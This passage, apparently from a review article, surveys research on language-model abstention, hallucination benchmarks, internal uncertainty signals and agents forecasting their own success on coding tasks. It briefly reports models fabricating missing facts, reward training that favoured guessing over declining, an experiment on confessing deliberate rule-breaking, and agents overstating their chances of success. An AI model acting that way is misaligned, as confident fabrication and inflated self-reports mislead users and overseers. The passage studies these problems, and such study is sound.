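Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A model that does well on open-rubric tests, which state the penalty, might still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

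### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines ordinary questions with over 35,000 that a model should not answer outright, all drawn from 20 datasets. It counts a reply as declining if the reply admits ignorance, expresses doubt or points out what is wrong with the question. The examples below are invented, except the one about the dog.

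| Type of question | Example | How models did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life in other galaxies? | well; almost perfectly on one dataset |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | unevenly, often accepting the premise |
| Answer has changed since training | Who is the prime minister now? | on one dataset, more accurate models declined less |
| Subjective | Which city is the most beautiful? | unevenly |
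| Missing facts | My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. How much should I give her? | unevenly and often badly |
| Unclear intent | How far is Springfield? | poorly |

The models did best on questions that nobody can answer. One likely reason is that their training text describes such questions as open, so a model can decline by recalling that the answer is unknown. The question about Noetherian rings is different for a beginner, because it has an answer and nothing in its wording shows that the beginner doesn't know it.

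Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined about equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason step by step declined unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They declined less often even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. In several of the datasets for those subjects, the researchers had deleted the information that came before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Some expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Giving one of them more time to reason raised its accuracy, but its rate of declining stayed flat or fell.

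Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The model got better at declining on most types of question while it learned from example conversations and human preferences, then got worse during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct responses. This supports the incentive argument because the last stage started from the same model that had just improved. However, the researchers only hypothesize that the reward caused the drop, and they didn't test a reward that gave credit for declining.

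A prompt describing when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models decline when they should, without causing many needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty. But if an instruction can restore some of the behaviour, training had not entirely destroyed the ability.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and it is uncertain whether the loss persists in models from late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, run at its highest reasoning level, leaves about half of a hard factual test unanswered, so a model can reason extensively and still decline often. But every question on that test has an answer, so the result does not show whether Argon would notice a false premise or ask for missing information, such as the dog's weight.

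### Equal scores, different habits

That factual test is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience* for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm released version 1.1 in October 2026 and says it removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each of 3,000 private questions once, without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics.

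Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines two main measures besides accuracy:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. It is easily confused with the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 10 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 70. The first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second 22%, although the second makes four times as many errors.

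The next table shows three results from late 2026, per 100 questions. The figures are rounded, and Carbon's numbers of right and wrong answers are calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 4–5 | 36–37 | 11% | 54 |

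Argon and Fable 5.1 have almost the same net score. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable 5.1 has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 24%, while Argon has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 4%. The near-tie depends on the scoring, in which one error cancels one right answer. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would lead by 20 points. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Argon would score 42 and Fable 5.1 only 2. A user who checks every answer may prefer Fable 5.1 for its 20 extra right answers, and a user who can't check any should prefer Argon. Fable 5.1 might also decline more often if the question stated a heavy penalty, so the table doesn't show how selective the models could be.

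When the first version appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leaders on that version later reached the low forties. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, or about 19 errors per 100 questions, while Argon got 50% right with a rate of 15%, or 7 to 8 errors. A model that knows more is evidently not always more likely to decline when it does not know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* had already reported that larger models were more accurate but did not have lower hallucination rates.

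It is unclear why Argon's rate fell from 15% on the first version to 4% on the second. Revising faulty questions would remove some apparent errors, but models scored 2 points lower on average on the second version, while Argon's net score rose by about 4 points.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and the absence of hallucination for 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and makes almost no errors, one more right answer adds as much to the accuracy part as one more wrong answer takes from the hallucination part, so a guess raises its expected score only if it is more than about 50% likely to be right. At least one general leaderboard therefore now rewards declining to answer, as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

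### Whether models can tell their truths from their errors

Better incentives help only if a model can identify the answers to withhold. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues conjectured that models can't do this well enough. Their case runs as follows:

1. Models have become more reliable on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising which facts they lack.
2. To remove errors while keeping right answers, a model needs discrimination, and calibration alone does not supply it.
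3. For realistic factual questions, published AUROC values mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.
4. At those values, removing most errors also removes many right answers.
5. The shortfall probably lies in the models themselves, and better ways of reading their confidence would not remove it.
6. Developers must therefore choose between models that make errors and models that withhold much of what they know.

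The fourth premise rests on their simulation, in which a model with an AUROC of 0.71 lost 52% of its right answers in cutting its errors from 25% to 5% of all questions. The loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95. After the cut, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 12% of the answers it gives are still wrong.

For the fifth premise, Yona and colleagues cite studies in which detectors trained on models' internal signals failed to carry over to new kinds of question. They also cite factual errors that models make with high confidence, and an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate rule-breaking but not false statements. This premise is the weakest step, because failing to find a signal doesn't prove that none exists. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that better detectors may succeed, but reply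 that success would require a single representation of truth covering even the rarest facts, which they doubt exists.

Honest hedging has been proposed as better than declining. The model would choose words that match how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. In principle, this is easier than judging whether the answer is true, because the model needs to track only its own behaviour. Current models do it badly. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency, the best typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. This kind of hedging also does not flag an error that the model would repeat every time.

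The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues is one test of the fourth premise. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 declined few questions by default, so their ordinary scores are roughly what they would get if they answered everything. The consistency check removed about two-thirds of their errors. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, removing that many errors would also remove about 38% of the right answers. The check removed fewer than that, about 14% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 and about 27% for Grok 4.

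### What Gemini 4 adds

The first premise fits Argon poorly. Artificial Analysis reported that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55% of questions right on the original AA-Omniscience and had a net score of 33. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 22% wrong. Argon got 5 points fewer right but made about a third as many errors, so its net score rose because it declined more often. Yona and colleagues could reply that a developer can get this result by raising the confidence threshold for answering, without making the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

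Judging that reply requires knowing how many questions Argon would get right if it had to answer all of them, and nobody has published that figure. The table shows what different values would imply on version 1.1. It counts partial answers as declined, and its last column uses only two levels of confidence, "answer" and "decline". A finer measure of confidence would probably give a higher AUROC.

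| Declined questions Argon would get right | Accuracy if made to answer | Share of its right answers it withholds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9% | 0.93 |
| 25% | 61% | 20% | 0.87 |
| 40% | 68% | 29% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 78% | 38% | 0.76 |

Earlier models give some guidance on how often a model would be right on questions it declines. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got about 9% of its declined questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of SimpleQA, and guessing raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, which implies that it got at least a quarter of those questions right. In the third row, Argon would match Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test, but would still be withholding 29% of its right answers to cut errors from 32% of all questions to 2%. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors that much would mean withholding about 78% of right answers.

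Argon therefore seems much better at declining the questions it would get wrong than the simulation would predict, unless it has far more knowledge than any other model tested. Its results are consistent with the strict form of the conjecture, since it still makes errors and presumably declines some questions it would get right. But the practical implication that a model must give up about half of its right answers to be reliable looks too pessimistic.

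Some of the improvement may come from the mix of questions. AA-Omniscience covers many fields and levels of obscurity, so a model can get a high AUROC by recognising which topics it knows poorly, even if it can't tell which questions within a topic it will get wrong. On questions of equal difficulty from a single field, Argon might do no better than older models.

Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 10 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones, so roughly four in five of the extra answers were right. Either Carbon has more knowledge, or Argon was declining questions that it would usually have got right.

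An open-rubric run with no penalty would supply the missing data for both models, and runs at several penalties would show the whole trade-off. Neither would show how Google lowered the hallucination rate. Google could have trained the model to apply a stricter threshold to the same confidence estimate, improved the estimate, or added a hidden check like the one that asks for two answers. Only an improved estimate would directly contradict Yona and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis' scores cannot distinguish between the three explanations.

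## What language models register internally about the limits of their knowledge

Abstention scores record whether a model declined to answer, but not why. Researchers look for the cause in the probabilities a model gives to words, in how its answers vary when a question is repeated, and in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They want to know whether a model has a signal for missing knowledge that differs from its signal for a question with many answers.

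Low confidence in a word does not by itself show whether a model lacks knowledge or whether many other words would also fit. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, a probability of 5% for "Finland" is a warning, because the lake is in Sweden. The same 5% for "lakes" in "Sweden has beautiful lakes" is harmless.

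### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, tested two kinds of self-assessment on models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the first, P(True), the researchers sampled an answer from a model, showed it to the model and recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. Larger models did better at this, and models judged an answer better after seeing several of their own answers.

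The model makes the other estimate, P(IK), short for "I know", before it gives any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict what share would be right. The table shows how well the largest model's estimates separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on the first four kinds |
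|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia kept some discrimination on new tasks but lost most of its calibration. On story completion, its estimates were uniformly low and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always estimating 50%.

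P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, depended on whether an answer was available. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article. P(IK) was less informative about what a particular model knew. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on trivia questions that only one of them got right, and each model's average estimate was only about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. This 2022 result is a precedent for Moran and Whiting's finding that models mostly recognise how difficult a question is in general.

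These experiments are weak evidence about questions with many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so a P(IK) of 75% would be accurate even if the model had not learned what "composite" means.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of words, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The method has three steps:

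1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

If six answers out of ten mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than confidence measures based on single words. The next table shows two situations that semantic entropy does not distinguish from others.

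| Situation | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | the right answer ten times | 0 bits |
| The model repeats an error | the same wrong answer ten times | 0 bits |
| The model is guessing | five different answers, twice each | 2.32 bits |
| The question has many valid answers | five valid answers, twice each | 2.32 bits |

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for arbitrary errors, which tend to change from one attempt to the next. It cannot detect a misconception that the model repeats every time. It also gives the same score to a model that knows five correct answers when asked to name a desert animal and a model that is guessing.

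### Seeing whether the model can be swayed

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) introduces iterative prompting, which is meant to show whether a model is guessing or the question has many answers. The researcher adds the model's first answer to the prompt, asks again, and measures how much the probabilities change. Johnson and colleagues' test with pairs of answers uses the same reasoning: someone who already knows the probabilities learns nothing useful from seeing one answer before predicting the other. The model's own guess can serve as the first answer because, as Kadavath and colleagues point out about their setup, a model cannot tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied.

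Ahdritz and colleagues built a similar test and illustrate it with the lake. Suppose the model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with Sweden (40%), Norway (40%) or Europe (20%), an entropy of 1.52 bits. The researcher then gives it the full sentence ending in "Sweden", followed by the same unfinished sentence. If the probability of Sweden rises to 90% and the others fall to 5% each, entropy drops to 0.57 bits, which suggests that the model lacked the answer but treated the sentence as having only one. "Sweden has beautiful", by contrast, has many reasonable endings, so after reading "Sweden has beautiful landscapes" the model should still give other endings a substantial probability.

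The first test of the idea used a small model trained on artificial yes/no questions resembling the coins in the first section. Some questions had an answer drawn at random once and then fixed, like a coin from the box. Others got a new random answer each time, like a fair coin. A label showed which kind each question was. The model began near 50% on unseen questions of both kinds, but after seeing an answer it changed its forecast only for the fixed ones.

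Ordinary text has no such labels, and the results were weaker. On Wikipedia text, the test had an AUROC of about 0.70 for identifying words that a much larger model could predict confidently, compared with 0.55 for entropy alone. It failed on another model family, Pythia, which tended to repeat whatever was in the prompt. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) add in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the benefits Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues reported came mainly on questions with several answers. That fits the purpose of the method, which has no obvious way to detect a false answer when the model is as confident in it as in a true one.

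### Asking other models

To address errors that a model repeats, Hamidieh and colleagues compare its answers with those of other models. They score how close two answers are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1.

1. Average the similarity among the model's own answers and subtract it from 1. This is its inconsistency.
2. Average the similarity between its answers and those of the other models, and subtract that from 1. This is the total uncertainty.
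3. Subtract the first figure from the second. The remainder is the epistemic part.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, its inconsistency is 0 and its total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it epistemic.

The researchers used five models of similar size from different companies. They compared ten answers, two from each model, with ten answers from a single model. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better than inconsistency alone on all ten tasks, and it raised AUROC by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The practical benefit was smaller. When models withheld the least certain fifth of their answers to the multi-fact questions, accuracy on the rest was 69.2%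 with total uncertainty and 66.2% with inconsistency alone.

*CoE* (2026) applies the earlier entropy decomposition to the same idea, using groups of answers with the same meaning. Disagreement between models is most useful when a question has one right answer that most of them know. In summarisation, models disagree because many summaries are good. A model that knows something the others don't also looks uncertain when it is right. As with any ensemble, models that all learned the same misconception agree on it. Because the evidence comes from other models, it can reveal an error without showing that the model itself registers any doubt.

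### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. Ahdritz and colleagues used probes to test whether a small model's activations separate words it could have predicted with more knowledge from words that nobody could predict. They had no true probabilities to train on, so they used a much larger model's predictions instead. When the small model's prediction of the next word was uncertain, they labelled the word knowable if the large model's prediction was almost certain, and unpredictable if it was uncertain too.

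A probe might succeed by detecting only the small model's level of uncertainty, or the fact that a full stop usually precedes an unpredictable word. The researchers therefore compared words for which the small model had similar uncertainty and balanced the words that came just before them. Probes on a 7-billion-parameter model still predicted the labels with an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia articles and, without further training, above 0.8 on computer code.

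This is the most direct evidence that a model represents the two kinds of uncertainty differently. But the labels depend on the larger model, so a word it is unsure of only because it lacks knowledge is labeled unpredictable. The main test also left out intermediate cases, and Ahdritz and colleagues say their classifiers still miss too many knowable words in realistic text to be practical.

Probes can also predict whether a whole answer is right. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025), probes on four small models reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on trivia, against 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True). The probes had the advantage of training on labelled answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies questions about a supplied document, where a model may fail by ignoring or misreading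 the text. It combines internal signals for reliance on the document, comprehension of it and honesty, and reports better results than other detectors, including on unfamiliar datasets.

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by altering the activations. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate directions, and found directions that indicate whether the model knows facts about a named person or thing. Changing these directions changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer or made something up, even though the researchers had found them in the version without chat training.

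Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features in a prompt about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model claimed that he played chess. Ordinary errors might arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact the user asked for.

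### Telling an unclear question from a hard one

Two studies from 2026 test whether models can distinguish unclear questions from questions beyond their ability. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and three options: answer, say that the question is unclear or lacks information, or say that it is beyond the model's ability. The correct response was "unclear" for questions with no single answer and "beyond me" for any answerable question that the model failed to get right.

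Each label's F1 score combines how often the model used the label when it should have with how often the label was correct when the model used it. The first two rows of the table show scores calculated for hypothetical models that never answer.

| Model | Knowledge: unclear | Knowledge: beyond me | Reasoning: unclear | Reasoning: beyond me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "unclear" | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
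| Picks a label by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary | 73% | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 68% | 41% | 68% | 0% |

Scores near 70% for "unclear" are only slightly above the 67% a model could get by calling every question unclear. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never correctly reported that a mathematical problem was beyond its ability, although its accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary version's. A model also loses credit for confidently giving a wrong answer, so low scores don't always mean that it confused the labels.

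Ren and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed gaps in their own knowledge to a flaw in the question, and sometimes did the reverse. Some models called a question vague when it asked which joke an editor had removed from a Wikipedia page on a certain date, though it had a definite answer. Others cited their own inability to find the working speeds of two chocolate makers, when the problem had left those speeds out.

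The test may still be too easy. The answerable mathematics problems came from olympiads, while the unanswerable ones were altered versions of much simpler exercises and other standard problems. A model could partly tell them apart by style or difficulty, much as some out-of-distribution detectors recognise which dataset an input came from.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. For example, one version might ask which side in the English Civil War supported the king, another might ask for either of the two main sides, and a third might ask which side supported "him", without saying who he is. The researchers tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. They scored each measure by how much the remaining answers improved as they withheld the ones it rated most uncertain. A score of 0 matches withholding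 answers at random, and 1 means perfect withholding.

| Measure | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

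All 16 uncertainty measures performed worse when questions had several valid answers or were ambiguous, but for opposite reasons. When a question had several valid answers, models divided the probability among them, so each answer looked doubtful. When a question was ambiguous, models almost never asked what the user meant. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Raising the confidence threshold to catch answers to ambiguous questions would therefore also reject many good answers to questions that have more than one.

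How well confidence stated in words performed depended heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1's stated confidence remained competitive on questions with several right answers. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test reasoning models or measures that read activations, so their results don't rule out an internal signal that separates the three cases.

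### Why a signal may not govern the answer

A person who doesn't know where a cyclist was born can still give a vaguer answer, such as "in Australia" or "in his home town". *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) names this behavior after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they have grounds for. The paper examines whether Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters do the same.

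The researchers took sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in" and replaced the real cyclist's name with similar-sounding invented names. Pythia's training text is public, so they could search it for a sample of the names. The typical real name appeared at least a hundred times and the typical invented one at most twice. Probes on models with more than 2 billion parameters separated real from invented names with an AUROC above 0.9. Another probe, applied just before the model completed the sentence, could predict whether the completion would be specific or general.

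The models overwhelmingly gave specific completions for both real and invented people. An unlucky first word might have committed them to a specific answer, so the researchers compared the probabilities of whole completions. The larger models still gave a wrong specific place a higher probability than a correct general one. The smallest models did the opposite, perhaps because they had learned few rare names.

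Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information but no policy for acting on it. Their choice of models limits how far this conclusion applies. Pythia models are trained only to imitate text, and an encyclopedia that mentions someone's birth usually names the place, so nothing in their training rewarded them for being vaguer about unfamiliar people. Chat training can supply such a policy, as the refusals in *Do I Know This Entity?* show, but rewarding guesses can work against it.

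If the signal exists but goes unused, a modest amount of training should bring it out. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence *p* after its answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which works out to 2*p* − *p*² or −*p*². Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 36% every time would have scored 0.23, so the model did more than lower its confidence across the board. The share of its errors stated with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

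Guo and colleagues found that this training left most of the model's internal representations intact, and inferred that it sharpened a signal already there. They also trained a model to mark doubtful steps while it was still reasoning. When they used a probe to select which marks to act on, the system flagged 88% of wrong answers as needing a document search, up from 15%. But this second kind of training changed the later layers much more than the first did, so it is weaker evidence that the signal existed beforehand.

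Ren and colleagues trained two small models to name the source of their uncertainty, using only mathematics problems. They rewarded right answers and correct labels, and penalised wrong answers. The "beyond me" score of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode rose from 19% to 61% on reasoning questions and from 36% to 54% on knowledge questions, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement on knowledge questions suggests that the model learned something more general than how to recognise hard mathematics problems. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved less on knowledge questions, from 8% to 21%. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B only on answerable problems, its score for recognising unclear reasoning questions fell from 69% to 21%.

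## Predicting one's own success before attempting a task

Most of the confidence estimates discussed so far concern an answer that the model has already produced. The model can inspect such an answer for mistakes, so a good estimate may reflect skill at checking rather than knowledge of its own abilities. A forecast made before the attempt tests that knowledge more directly, because there is no answer to check yet. It also comes early enough to prevent a serious failure.

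A forecast of one's own success can distinguish between cases where the forecaster gives the answer the same probability. A beginner who gives 50% to a yes/no question about Noetherian rings should give nearly 0% to the question "Could you prove your answer?"

### Short tasks and paid contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks in one attempt, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers switched reasoning off because a model that reasons before replying could solve the task first and then report the result as a forecast.

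Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt warned that a failure would be very costly. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they could not (measured by AUROC). More capable models were not generally better on either measure. Claude models were the exception and improved on both as capability rose, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

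In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. An accepted job earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and declining was free. The researchers chose jobs so that a model would succeed on half of them. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. The model could see the results of its earlier jobs, and the researchers told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

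All the models were still overconfident at the ninth offer, but some had changed their behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had not learned from failure which jobs it could do. It earned more because it accepted fewer offers, using its existing ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. For example, a model that accepts half the offers and succeeds on 70% of those earns 20 cents per offer, but would earn nothing if it accepted them all.

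The models' decisions closely followed their stated estimates. For each model, a confidence threshold that varied with its current balance predicted nearly all its choices. Low profits therefore came mainly from inflated estimates, not from bad reasoning about risk. The test is easier than it looks because the original models had either all solved or all failed each job. A model could do well by recognising what is hard for models in general, and Moran and Whiting found that models' confidence mostly reflects this general difficulty.

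The third experiment used 499 faults in real software projects, each of which takes many steps to fix. Ten models gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every command they ran. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first command. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

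### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the project's code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version, it had to search the patch for bugs before estimating. Some averages in the table are calculated from the published gaps between estimates and success rates.

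| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In the paper's most striking result, Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate after seeing the patch, but the actual rate was 22%. Its forecasts before the work were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks by likelihood of success.

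For all three models, the estimate made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than the ordinary review afterwards, even though it used less information. This is weak evidence, because 100 tasks are too few to measure such small differences. GPT-5.2 Codex's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. In their larger experiment, Barkan and colleagues found significant changes in the opposite direction for four models. Those models judged work they had done themselves and could run the code, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer could only read. Extra information may therefore help a model that can test its work but mislead one that only sees a plausible result.

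Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers anchor on how reasonable a finished patch looks. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the early estimate was 45%, because the model would need to know an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. If anchoring is the cause, searching for bugs should lower confidence more on bad patches than on good ones. Confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes for Gemini, and by 16 and 8 for Claude, though neither difference is statistically significant. For GPT it fell about equally on both, so a simple correction for overconfidence would have had the same effect.

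Models' preference for their own work explains less of their overconfidence. In a small test, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Claude's doubts during a task were not much use either. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks where Claude went on to succeed than on those where it failed, so a user who stopped the work when confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that would have succeeded.

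### Small and large models

Overconfidence could also arise because a model's estimates respond too little to difficulty. A forecaster that gives about 75% for every task will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that three models from 2024 were less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) provides newer evidence on this from tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer terminal. It compares GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two 9-billion-parameter models. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. The forecasts below are the sum of each model's success rate and its published overconfidence.

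| Model | Forecast, easier set | Solved | Forecast, harder set | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The forecasts responded to difficulty. Qwen's success rate fell by about 20 points on the harder set, and its forecast fell by 17. Most of the overconfidence here was already present on the easier set, so insensitivity to difficulty explains little of it.

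The weakest model overestimated its own success the most, as in the Dunning–Kruger effect in people. The large model, GLM-5.2, was less overconfident largely because it solved more tasks, so its smaller error doesn't show that it is much better at judging its own ability. On the easier set, the three models' forecasts were within 9 percentage points of one another, while their success rates differed by as much as 31. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both forecast 88% success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

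GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier set, at 0.21, against 0.30 and 0.40 for the other two models. But forecasting 73%, GLM-5.2's actual success rate, for every task would have scored about 0.20. The comparison includes only one large model, and one of the small models is a further-trained version of the other. Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC for the forecasts, so their results don't show how well the models ranked tasks by their chance of success.

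### People and chatbots on the same questions

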